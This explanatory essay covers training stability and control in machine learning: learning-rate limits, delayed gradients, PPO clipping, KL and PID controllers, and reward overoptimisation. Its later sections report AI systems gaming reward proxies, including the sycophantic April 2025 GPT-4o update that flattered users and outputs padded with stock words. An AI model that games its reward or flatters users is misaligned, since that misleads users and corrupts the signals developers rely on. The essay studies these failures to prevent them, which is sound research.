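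Measuring sharpness directly takes too much computation for large models. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) instead look for the smallest learning rate at which the next step would increase the loss, which takes five or six forward passes. Using this method, they found rising curvature in OLMo-2, an openly released language model with 7 billion weights.

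They also found that step size can affect what a model is good at after further training. Steps large enough to leave the region where the pretraining loss is low gave better results on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, while staying in that region gave better results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of the classical rule on language models, examining over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million weights. They replaced the real loss around a checkpoint with a quadratic approximation and simulated further training on that approximation.

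The real runs remained stable, but the plain approximation diverged at every learning rate because of *negative curvature*, where the loss bends downward in some directions. If the curvature is −1, the multiplying factor at each step is 1 + learning rate. This is above 1 for any positive rate, so a smaller learning rate slows the divergence but doesn't prevent it.

Cai and colleagues then cancelled the negative curvature and repeated the simulations. In one example, the approximation stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times, so the real run was close to its limit. This was common, but it disappeared when batches were small or the learning rate had dropped far enough. Runs with a peak learning rate of 0.04 were at about ten times their estimated limit on average, and they ended with a higher loss than runs at more moderate rates.

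Muon, an optimiser that developers increasingly use for pretraining, gives the update to each weight matrix roughly equal strength in all its directions. For a single weight with a quadratic loss, three things happen at the same learning rate: a step leaves the loss unchanged, the next step undoes it, and errors neither grow nor shrink. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, trained models of up to a billion weights using Muon without momentum. They found that steps that left the loss roughly unchanged were far from undoing each other, so the three no longer coincided. In two smaller models, raising the learning rate partway through training could increase the loss at first and still lead to a lower validation loss at the end, so a temporary rise in loss doesn't prove that the learning rate is too high.

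The classical rule correctly predicts when the swings begin and how momentum shifts that point. It fails to predict what happens next because it treats the curvature as fixed, whereas in a network the swings change it. This is a weakness of linear analysis, not of control theory in general. Damian and colleagues' explanation is itself a feedback loop, and *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* corrects the limit for different optimisers using the root locus, a standard control-engineering tool for studying how a loop behaves as its gain increases. But researchers developed the explanation after they had seen networks survive at the limit, and the linear rule could not have shown that these runs were safe.

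### Gradients that arrive late

The limits so far assume that each gradient comes from the current weights. When many machines share the work, a gradient may come from weights that are several updates old. If the delay is d steps and k is the learning rate times the curvature, then:

new error = current error − k × (error d steps ago)

With no delay and k = 1, a single step removes the whole error. If the gradient is one step old, the errors instead cycle through 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and never settle. At k = 1.9, which is stable without a delay, the same one-step delay makes the errors oscillate and grow, with values of 1, 1, −0.9, −2.8, −1.1 and 4.2.

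We can find the limit for any delay by treating the error as the horizontal position of a point moving around a circle of radius 1. At the limit, the swings stay the same size, so the point advances by the same angle θ at every step. The straight line from one position to the next has length 2 × sin(θ/2), which must equal the size of the correction, k.

The directions must match too. The line points 90° + θ/2 ahead of the current position. The correction points away from the position d steps ago, which is 180° − d × θ ahead of the current one. Setting the two equal gives θ = 180° / (2d + 1), and therefore:

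limit on k = 2 × sin(90° / (2d + 1))

| Delay in steps | Limit on learning rate × curvature | Largest learning rate if curvature is 10 | Steps per full swing at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.062 | 10 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.018 | 34 |
| 16 | 0.095 | 0.0095 | 66 |

A delay of 16 steps lowers the step-size limit by a factor of about 21. When training is unstable, the error changes sign at every step if there is no delay, but with a long delay it drifts in one direction for many steps before turning back.

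### Clipping the policy ratio

Delay is a practical problem in reward training because models take a long time to generate responses. In a synchronous system, every machine waits for the slowest response before the next update. An asynchronous system keeps updating the policy while older copies of it are still generating responses. This makes better use of the hardware, but the policy then learns from responses it might no longer produce.

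PPO, the reward-training method behind InstructGPT, has a safeguard for this situation. For each token it computes:

ratio = token's probability now / its probability when sampled

objective = the smaller of (ratio × advantage) and (clipped ratio × advantage)

The clipped ratio is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy produced it, kept within a range that is commonly 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.5 when it was produced, and its advantage is 1. The objective grows with the token's probability up to 0.6. Above 0.6 the objective is flat, so this token's gradient is zero and no longer pushes its probability higher. If the advantage is −1, the objective is flat below 0.4.

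Taking the smaller value allows corrections. If the probability of the good token has fallen to 0.3, its ratio is 0.6 and the unclipped value is smaller, so the gradient still pushes the probability up.

Clipping limits changes to the policy's probabilities, whereas the learning rate scales changes to its weights. The limit is soft because updates on other tokens can still push a token's probability outside the clipping range. If the responses were sampled from the current policy, every probability ratio is exactly 1 at the first update, so clipping doesn't restrain that update, however large the learning rate.

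*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (Haque, Islam and Karray, 2026) describes further safeguards, used in training models of 70 million to 410 million weights with PPO. In the smallest models, rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic could produce ratios above a million. Haque and colleagues switched to higher-precision numbers, skipped any minibatch whose average ratio exceeded 5, and restored the previous weights if an update produced invalid values.

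### Collapse and gradient alignment

Clipping does not guarantee stable training on old responses. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on mathematics problems using GRPO with PPO's clipping. Training was stable with fresh responses, but when the responses came from a policy 8 updates old, reward and accuracy collapsed at around step 220. Older responses led to earlier collapse, at around step 150 for 16 updates and step 130 for 32. None of the collapsed runs recovered.

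Xu and colleagues found a warning sign of collapse in the cosine similarity of successive gradients. With fresh responses, the similarity stayed close to zero, so each update pointed in a largely new direction. With old responses, it rose well before the collapse, at around step 80 in the run that failed at step 150.

The table of delays suggests a possible reason. A long delay makes an unstable error drift slowly, and during the drift successive gradients point the same way. The formula only approximates asynchronous reward training, because it assumes a gradient computed at old weights, while asynchronous training computes the gradient at the current weights using old responses. Xu and colleagues give a related explanation, in which old responses bias each gradient toward the previous update.

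Their remedy, *gradient alignment control* (GAC), compares each gradient with the previous one before updating the weights:

- If the similarity is between −0.05 and 0.05, the update goes ahead unchanged.
- If its size is between 0.05 and 0.3, GAC shrinks the part of the gradient that lies along the previous one.
- If its size is 0.3 or more, GAC skips the update.

For example, if the previous gradient was (1, 0) and the new one is (0.2, 0.98), the similarity is 0.2. GAC multiplies the first entry by 0.05/0.2 and leaves the second unchanged, which gives (0.05, 0.98). The lower threshold comes from runs with fresh responses, in which 83% to 99% of updates fell below it, depending on the model.

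With responses 16 updates old, GAC recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. The figures are averages over seven mathematics tests:

| Model | Fresh responses | Old responses | Old responses with GAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% | 21.4% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.9% | 32.9% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 48.0% | 53.7% |

Two competing methods that adjust the clipping or a similar constraint reached at most 49.8% on the largest model. Xu and colleagues call alignment a likely cause of the collapse. The results support this but don't settle it, because GAC also shrinks some updates and skips others, and smaller steps are the standard remedy for delay. All the tests were on mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so they don't show how well GAC would work with a reward model or on long tasks with tools.

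### Stable training with the wrong target

A stable run converges on what its signal rewards, whether or not the developers intended it. The factor 1 − 10 × learning rate depends on the curvature and the step size, but not on where the minimum is. If a labelling mistake changed the loss from 5 × w² to 5 × (w − 3)², the weight would settle at 3 as reliably as it settled at 0, and the limit on the learning rate would still be 0.2.

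The refusal model's training requests fixed only the sum of its two weights, so the intended rule and the keyword filter fit them equally well. The loss has a curvature of 2 in the direction that raises both weights together, so any learning rate below 1 brings the sum to its target. This limit is the same whichever rule the model learns.

Haque and colleagues' experiments show the same gap. All fifteen combinations of model and dataset trained stably, but the researchers report improvement over the starting model only where that model was fluent and the reward was informative. They made the reward model's rejected examples by cutting sentences short, shuffling sentences or pairing a prompt with text from a different example. The reward model learned to recognise text that was complete, in order and on topic, which a news summary can be even if it contains a false claim.

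## Controllers that run inside training

Some training runs contain a literal controller. Developers choose a target for a measurable quantity, and a few lines of code compare each measurement with the target and adjust a setting to move the quantity toward it. In reward training for language models, the quantity can be the KL divergence from the reference model. In robotics, it can be a count of harmful events, such as collisions.

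### Holding the KL divergence at a target

The KL penalty multiplies the policy's divergence from the reference model by β and subtracts the result from the reward. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights to continue passages from books in a chosen style. Runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments the researchers therefore fixed the divergence they wanted and let a controller find β:

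relative error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × relative error)

Suppose the target divergence is 6 nats and the policy has reached 9. The relative error is 0.5, clipping cuts it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. If the divergence stays that high, β doubles in about 35 updates (1.02^35 ≈ 2). At 6.6 nats the relative error is 0.1 and β rises by only 1%. Below the target, β falls by at most 2% per update. Clipping limits how much one noisy measurement can change β.

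The sensor in this loop is unusually good because the developers can compute the probability of each sampled response under both the policy and the reference model. A response with a log-probability of −20 under the policy and −27 under the reference model contributes 7 nats, and the average over many responses estimates the divergence. The estimate contains sampling noise, but it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Ziegler and colleagues used set-points of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment.

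The actuator also works in a known direction. Let R1 and K1 be the average reward and divergence of the best policy at β1, and let R2 and K2 be those of the best policy at a larger value, β2. Each policy is the best one for its own β, so:

R1 − β1 × K1 ≥ R2 − β1 × K2

R2 − β2 × K2 ≥ R1 − β2 × K1

Adding the two lines cancels the rewards and leaves (β2 − β1) × (K1 − K2) ≥ 0. Since β2 is larger than β1, K2 can't be larger than K1. Raising β therefore never increases the divergence of the best policy, whatever the reward measures. During training, the policy hasn't yet reached its optimum, so its divergence responds to β with some delay.

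Ziegler and colleagues call their rule a proportional controller because each change in β is proportional to the clipped error. But the logarithm of β is approximately a running total of past errors, so the rule is also integral control, which is how Hu and Lessard describe gradient descent. Therefore, if the loop settles, the measured divergence settles at the target.

Integral action also compensates for changes in the size of the rewards. Only the ratio of reward to β affects the best policy, so if a new reward model doubled every reward, a fixed β would let the policy move farther from the reference model. The controller would raise β until it had doubled too. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adapts its coefficient because the scale of its reward varies between teacher models in a way that nobody can calibrate beforehand. The reward for a token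 is the teacher's log-probability for that token minus the log-probability from the teacher's own reference model. The controller adjusts the coefficient according to whether the average reward in the batch is positive or negative, rather than aiming for a particular KL divergence.

Adaptive control can fail even when the sensor is accurate. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run with an adaptive controller in which the reward began to fall midway through training. By then the policy had moved far from the starting model, and the KL term had grown large enough to dominate the reward. PPO without the penalty reached a high reward, but at a much higher divergence. One would expect this behavior from a controller that reacts to an error only after it has built up.

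### Choosing the target, or doing without one

A controller can hold a target but can't set it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes tests with different fixed coefficients. Finding the best range required people to read and rate the model's answers. Their ratings were poor at both 0 and 2, and best at about 0.01 to 0.02.

Ziegler and colleagues use a penalty to preserve variety in the model's output and to keep the policy in the range where the reward model's scores are valid. In the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because the human judges rated only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The case for a penalty is weaker when a program checks the answers to maths problems, because the program's accuracy doesn't fall as the policy moves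 away from the reference model.

Some recent recipes keep the penalty, including *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* and the image-reasoning system in *Pixelis* (Zhou, 2026), but they are too few to show what most developers do. A recipe can also use a penalty without a controller. Ziegler and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 for summarising news articles and 0.03 for summarising Reddit posts.

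### PID control in Pixelis

Pixelis is an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and videos by using tools to zoom in, outline objects, track them across frames and read text. During reward training, a PID controller adjusts the weight of the KL penalty to keep the divergence close to 0.15 per token, and between 0.10 and 0.20. This target is roughly comparable to the earlier ones, since 6 nats over a 24-token continuation is 0.25 nats per token.

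Suppose such a controller has proportional, integral and derivative gains of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10, and a target divergence of 0.15. In the standard PID formula, a divergence of 0.20 is an error of 0.05, so the proportional term contributes 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015. The integral term contributes 0.0025 after one update and, if the error stays the same, equals the proportional term after six. The derivative term contributes 0.005 if the divergence just rose from 0.15, and nothing once the divergence stops changing.

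Pixelis also keeps training on the questions it receives in use. During reward training, the reference is the frozen model that had learned from demonstrations, but in use it is a slow-moving average of the policy's own recent weights. Because this reference follows the policy, the policy can stay within 0.20 of it and still end up very far from where it began. In this stage, the corridor therefore limits how fast the policy drifts but not how far.

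Zhou reports that the divergence stayed below 0.2 with these safeguards, and that without them it rose above 0.4 and accuracy collapsed. This is good evidence for restraining the policy, but it doesn't show that PID control is better than the simpler 2019 rule or a well-chosen fixed β, because the comparison removed the safeguards altogether.

### Limits on harm

A KL target can also be treated as a limit: find the policy with the highest reward whose divergence is at most 6 nats. In that problem β is a Lagrange multiplier, a price that training adjusts until the limit holds. The same method works for other limits. Suppose a robot should reach its goals as often as possible while averaging no more than a set number of collisions per episode. Developers call the collisions the *cost* and train with:

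objective = average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

new λ = λ + K × (average cost − limit), or 0 if the result is negative

The policy changes to raise the objective, while the Lagrange multiplier λ rises as long as the cost exceeds the limit. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out that this is integral control, in which λ is the running total of the error, the cost limit is the set-point and the policy's training is the plant.

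A small example shows why the method overshoots. Let the pursuit of reward add 2 collisions per episode at every update, and let each unit of λ remove 1:

next cost = cost + 2 − λ

The cost holds steady when λ is 2. In this example, the limit is 10, K is 0.1, and λ is still 0 when the cost first reaches the limit, which is where the table starts. The table compares this integral rule with one that adds a proportional term, λ = 0.5 × (cost − limit) + 0.1 × (sum of all errors so far).

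| Update | Cost, integral only | λ, integral only | Cost, with proportional term | λ, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 16.4 | 1.7 | 12.3 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 4.0 | 10.6 | 2.2 |
| 15 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 10.1 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 10.4 | 0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

With integral control alone, λ keeps growing until the cost is back at the limit, and by then λ is 4, twice what is needed. The cost falls to 3.6, so the robot is giving up reward to be more careful than the limit requires. Then λ shrinks, and the cycle repeats about every 20 updates without dying out. λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. Stooke and colleagues observed the same lag when they trained a simulated four-legged robot, and describe it as characteristic of badly tuned integral controllers.

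The proportional term responds immediately to the current excess, so the cost never rises above 12.9. On its own, this term couldn't bring the cost down to the limit. At a cost of 14, it would give λ = 0.5 × 4 = 2, just enough to hold the cost steady at 4 above the limit, like the heated room that stayed 2 degrees too cold.

The mathematics is the same as for a weight on a spring. Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 analysis in which the multiplier acts as the spring, pulling the policy back toward the limit, and the curvature of the reward and cost acts as friction. The example swings forever because it has no curvature, and so no friction. The proportional term adds friction in the direction in which the cost changes.

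They also add a derivative term that responds only when the cost is rising. Suppose the limit is 10, the running total is zero, and the cost climbs from 7 to 9 in one update. The proportional term is 0.5 × (9 − 10) = −0.5, which on its own would leave λ at 0. A derivative term with a gain of 1 adds 2 and brings λ to 1.5, so the policy is penalized before its cost exceeds the limit.

### Results with one limit

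Stooke and colleagues tested these rules in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals or press buttons in an arena full of hazards. Under the integral rule, the cost oscillated, or overshot its limit and settled slowly, in most environments. Adding a proportional term damped the swings while keeping rewards high. In four environments with different robots, it reduced the total amount by which the cost exceeded its limit over training, for every integral gain they tried below 0.1. In their example, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

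A high integral gain could also suppress the oscillations, but it made λ jump between extremes, and the robots earned less reward. The proportional term kept λ fairly steady, so the policy could keep learning its task at every update.

The right gains depend on the scale of the rewards. If the rewards are ten times larger, λ must be ten times larger to balance them, so the same gains act as if they were a tenth as large. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio between the sizes of the reward and cost gradients. Learning curves were then nearly identical when they scaled the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10.

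The controller achieved this without equations for how a policy responds to λ, but it needed a cost that the simulator could count and a multiplier that reliably reduced that cost.

### Several limits at once

With several limits, each cost has its own multiplier, and changing one multiplier can change the cost that another controls. *LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) studies a simulated ball that earns reward for circling quickly, with separate costs for leaving a boundary, moving too fast and moving too slowly. Raising the multiplier on slowness makes the ball speed up, which can raise the speeding cost. If one more unit of speed lowers the slowness cost by 1 and raises the speeding cost by 1, and both multipliers are 3, their effects on speed cancel, even though the ball may be breaking both limits at different moments of the same episode.

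Lim and Yoo trained PPO with PID multipliers on this task, using 30 combinations of gains and five random seeds for each. The integral gains ranged from 0.0001 to 1, but only a narrow range, which included 0.001, tracked the limits fairly steadily. They conclude that the robustness found with a single limit can weaken when several limits act through the same policy.

The result comes from Lim and Yoo's test of a rival to their own method, which solves a small optimisation problem at every update to find a step that approximately satisfies all the limits. Their curves also average over all settings of the other two gains, which could hide a combination that works well.

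The PID formula that Lim and Yoo print adds the three terms to the *old* multiplier, whereas Stooke and colleagues compute the multiplier afresh from them each time. Adding to the old value integrates the error twice. With the printed formula, the gains of 0.5 and 0.1 that settled the cost within 20 updates in the collision example would produce growing swings. The difference may be only a notation error, because Lim and Yoo ran an existing implementation. If the code did follow the printed formula, some of the sensitivity to gains would come from the formula rather than from having several limits.

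### A controlled number and the intended objective

Holding the KL divergence at its target fixes how far the policy moves from the reference model but not in which direction. If the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, a policy that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a KL divergence of 0.37 nats from it, and so does a policy that gives them 0.1 and 0.9. A KL controller treats the two policies identically, even if only the first answer is right.

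A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training optimized for negative sentiment while still keeping the model close to natural language. The labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. An on-target KL reading would not have alerted them, because the text was fluent. They suggest giving every labeller a way to stop a run, like the cord that Toyota's workers can pull to halt the assembly line.

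A cost limit controls the measured cost, which may differ from the real one. If a simulator registers only half of a robot's collisions and the limit is 50, integral action will bring the registered number to 50 and the real number to 100. The multiplier also stops working when training ends, so it can't bring collisions back down if they rise when the robot moves to a more crowded building.

When Pixelis trains during use, it has no correct answers to learn from. It samples several attempts at a question and rewards those that agree with the majority, so if most attempts share a mistake, training reinforces the mistake even when the divergence stays inside its corridor. To address this, Zhou gives attempts less weight when the model is uncertain and skips the reward update when confidence in the consensus is too low. In stress tests with deliberately misleading majorities, this improved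 accuracy where simple majority voting had drifted.

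## Rewards as imperfect measurements

If a thermometer reads 1 degree too high, integral action holds the room 1 degree too cold. In reward training, the reward takes the thermometer's place. It is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for how well a response serves the intended objective, and every practical proxy scores some responses wrongly. The harm depends on the kind of error.

### Noise, bias and errors that training finds

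*Random noise* differs from one measurement to the next. Suppose a faulty checking program reports the wrong result 20% of the time, at random. A correct answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2, instead of 1 and 0. The average gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, so the expected policy gradient points in the same direction but is 60% as large. Training needs more samples, but it still makes correct answers more likely.

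A *constant bias* adds the same amount to every score. It makes the heated room too warm or too cold, because the controller compares the reading with a fixed target. In reward training it does no harm, because subtracting the average reward removes it.

The dangerous errors are those that stay the same for a given response but differ between responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.2, and a reward model scores them 0.9, 0.7 and 1.5. The reference model gives the third answer only one time in a thousand and splits the rest evenly between the other two. A test on typical answers would find a reward model that is off by 0.1 and ranks them correctly. The formula for the best policy, with each probability multiplied by exp(score/β) and rescaled, shows what training does with the rare mistake:

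| Policy | Probability of the third answer | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Best policy at β = 0.2 | 0.029 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Best policy at β = 0.1 | 0.42 | 1.14 | 0.65 |
| Best policy at β = 0.05 | 0.997 | 1.50 | 0.20 |

The score rises with each row of the table, while the true reward improves slightly and then falls sharply. At first, training mostly shifts probability from the second answer to the first, which has a higher true reward. Under weaker penalties, the overrated answer becomes the most likely.

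A policy can change in a vast number of ways, and training reinforces any change that raises the reward, whether it improves the answers or increases the error in how the reward measures them. A heater can't increase a thermometer's error like this, because it can only make the room warmer or cooler.

### Goodhart's law

The general principle is *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the reward in a way its designers did not intend. *Overoptimisation* means continuing to train after a higher proxy score has stopped meaning a better result.

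Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, apply a classification of Goodhart effects into four types. In *regressional* Goodhart, the score is the true reward plus independent error, and selecting high scores partly selects lucky errors. If both parts are normally distributed with an average of zero:

expected true reward = score × (variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of error)

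When the true reward and the measurement error have equal variances, a response that scores 4 has an expected true reward of only 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected true reward of 3. Because the expected true reward still rises with the score, errors of this type make the gains from training smaller than the scores indicate, but they don't make training harmful.

*Extremal* Goodhart can make the true reward fall. Suppose annotators compare answers of 100 to 300 words, and the longer answer is usually better. A reward model may learn that longer is always better, which is nearly correct in that range but badly wrong for a 3,000-word answer. Training then moves the policy toward lengths that nobody compared. Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to cause most of the decline in true reward in their experiments.

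In *causal* Goodhart, the reward model relies on a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to do this, and warned that the trends they measured might not hold for models that could.

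### Overoptimisation curves

To measure overoptimisation, researchers have to know the true reward, but collecting enough human judgements is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion weights on up to 90,000 of these. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

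They used PPO and a simpler method called *best-of-n*, in which the policy writes n responses and a program returns the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n changes no weights, but it does change the distribution of responses. If u is a response's rank from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the winner's density at u is n × u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this density gives the divergence from the original policy:

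KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 16 responses gives 1.8 nats, and the best of 1,000 gives 5.9. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed two curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The scores start at zero for the original policy. The constant a describes the gain per unit of distance, and b describes how quickly errors reduce that gain. Both constants depend on the reward model and the method.

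The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero. This happens at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing among about 147 responses. The gold score there is 1. Choosing among 22,000 responses gives d = 3 and lowers the score to 0.75. At d = 4, which would take about 24 million responses, the score is back to zero, the same as with no selection.

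For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is a − b × ln d − b. The score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b × d. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.24, the peak is at d = 4.5, a KL divergence of d² = 20 nats, with a gold score of 1.08. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both for improvement and for overoptimisation, so the safety of a KL target for one method is little evidence that the same target is safe for another.

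Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data for n up to 1,000, and it then fitted a new experiment with n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion weights gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

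These experiments also bear on the KL controllers described earlier, because adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given divergence. The penalty acted like stopping the run early, which is useful if the developers know where to stop. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Preference data and distance

Dropping the reward model does not prevent overoptimisation. DPO trains directly on preferences, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods. The paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. Adding a length correction to the objective did not fix the overoptimisation and may have worsened it.

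Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one:

greatest gain in true reward ≈ constant × √(the smaller of ln M and K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. The best of N independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is, on average, about σ × √(2 × ln N) above the mean. Picking the best of N uses roughly ln N nats of KL divergence, so with perfect knowledge of the rewards, a limit of K nats allows a gain of about σ × √(2K). But M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and in this simplified model they give no information about any others. So even a perfect learner can do no better than finding the best of those 2M.

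Because of the logarithm, adding data helps slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(ln M) by only 40%, from 2.5 to 3.6. Developers need about 2.7 times as many comparisons for each additional nat of divergence they want to use safely.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and ln M explained 99.0%, so that result barely distinguishes the two formulas. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. The trend held when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels, as expected of errors that average out. However, all the labels came from a model, and the experiments reweighted or selected existing responses instead of training a policy.

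Agreeing with the gold model is also easier than meeting the intended objective. Gao and colleagues point out that human labels can be wrong, for instance when people prefer a response that only appears to do what they want. Training on more such labels would make the reward model reproduce the same mistake more precisely.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, is an example of such a mistake. The new version showed *sycophancy*, the tendency to please people at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

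OpenAI combines many reward signals in training, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings are often informative, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

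A weighted average of two useful signals can favor a flattering answer over an honest one if user ratings get enough weight. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight of 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.88 to 0.66. With the same scores but a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70.

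The real update also changed the use of memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It does not report a training run without the ratings, so readers can't tell from the explanation how much the ratings contributed.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no release test for it. It gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

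The user trial was a weak check on this error because it could share the training signal's bias. OpenAI says such trials rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, training on ratings produces more flattery, and a trial based on ratings then shows an improvement.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. It later added that it would test for sycophancy before release and let behavioural problems block a launch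 even when the metrics look good.

### Penalties written during training

One possible repair is to replace the reward model as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies if developers divide a run into k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each. Every stage covers a distance of d/k, so the total is:

gold score = d × (a − b × ln d + b × ln k)

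The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high. This assumes that the distances add up and that each new reward model is as reliable around the current policy as the first one was around the original. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short. Where the formula holds, using a new reward model at each stage delays the decline but does not prevent it.

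Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep the reward model and correct its errors during the run. In their method, *Dynalize*, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's responses every five training steps, together with their scores. It looks for suspicious patterns among the responses that the reward model favours, and can add one new penalty at a time to a list. A smaller model checks every response against the list:

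training reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

A response that scores 1.4 but triggers two penalties ends up with 0.4, so it ranks below a response that scores 0.9 and triggers none. A penalty is removed from the list once none of the sampled responses trigger it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a model with 35 billion weights for 200 steps on two tasks that no program can check. One was replying to patients as a counsellor, the other was writing stories. Separate benchmarks, scored by other language models, served as the estimate of true quality:

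| Task | Training reward | Best benchmark score | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Story writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Story writing | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, scores kept rising while benchmark results declined. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single reply that starts with "Okay" is harmless, and a reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot detect that most of the others start the same way. Dynalize can detect this repetition because it compares many responses.

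The counselling scores came from the same language model that wrote the penalties, so they could have favoured Dynalize. But the advantage held with other judges, one of which gave final scores of 4.06 with Dynalize and 3.54 without it.

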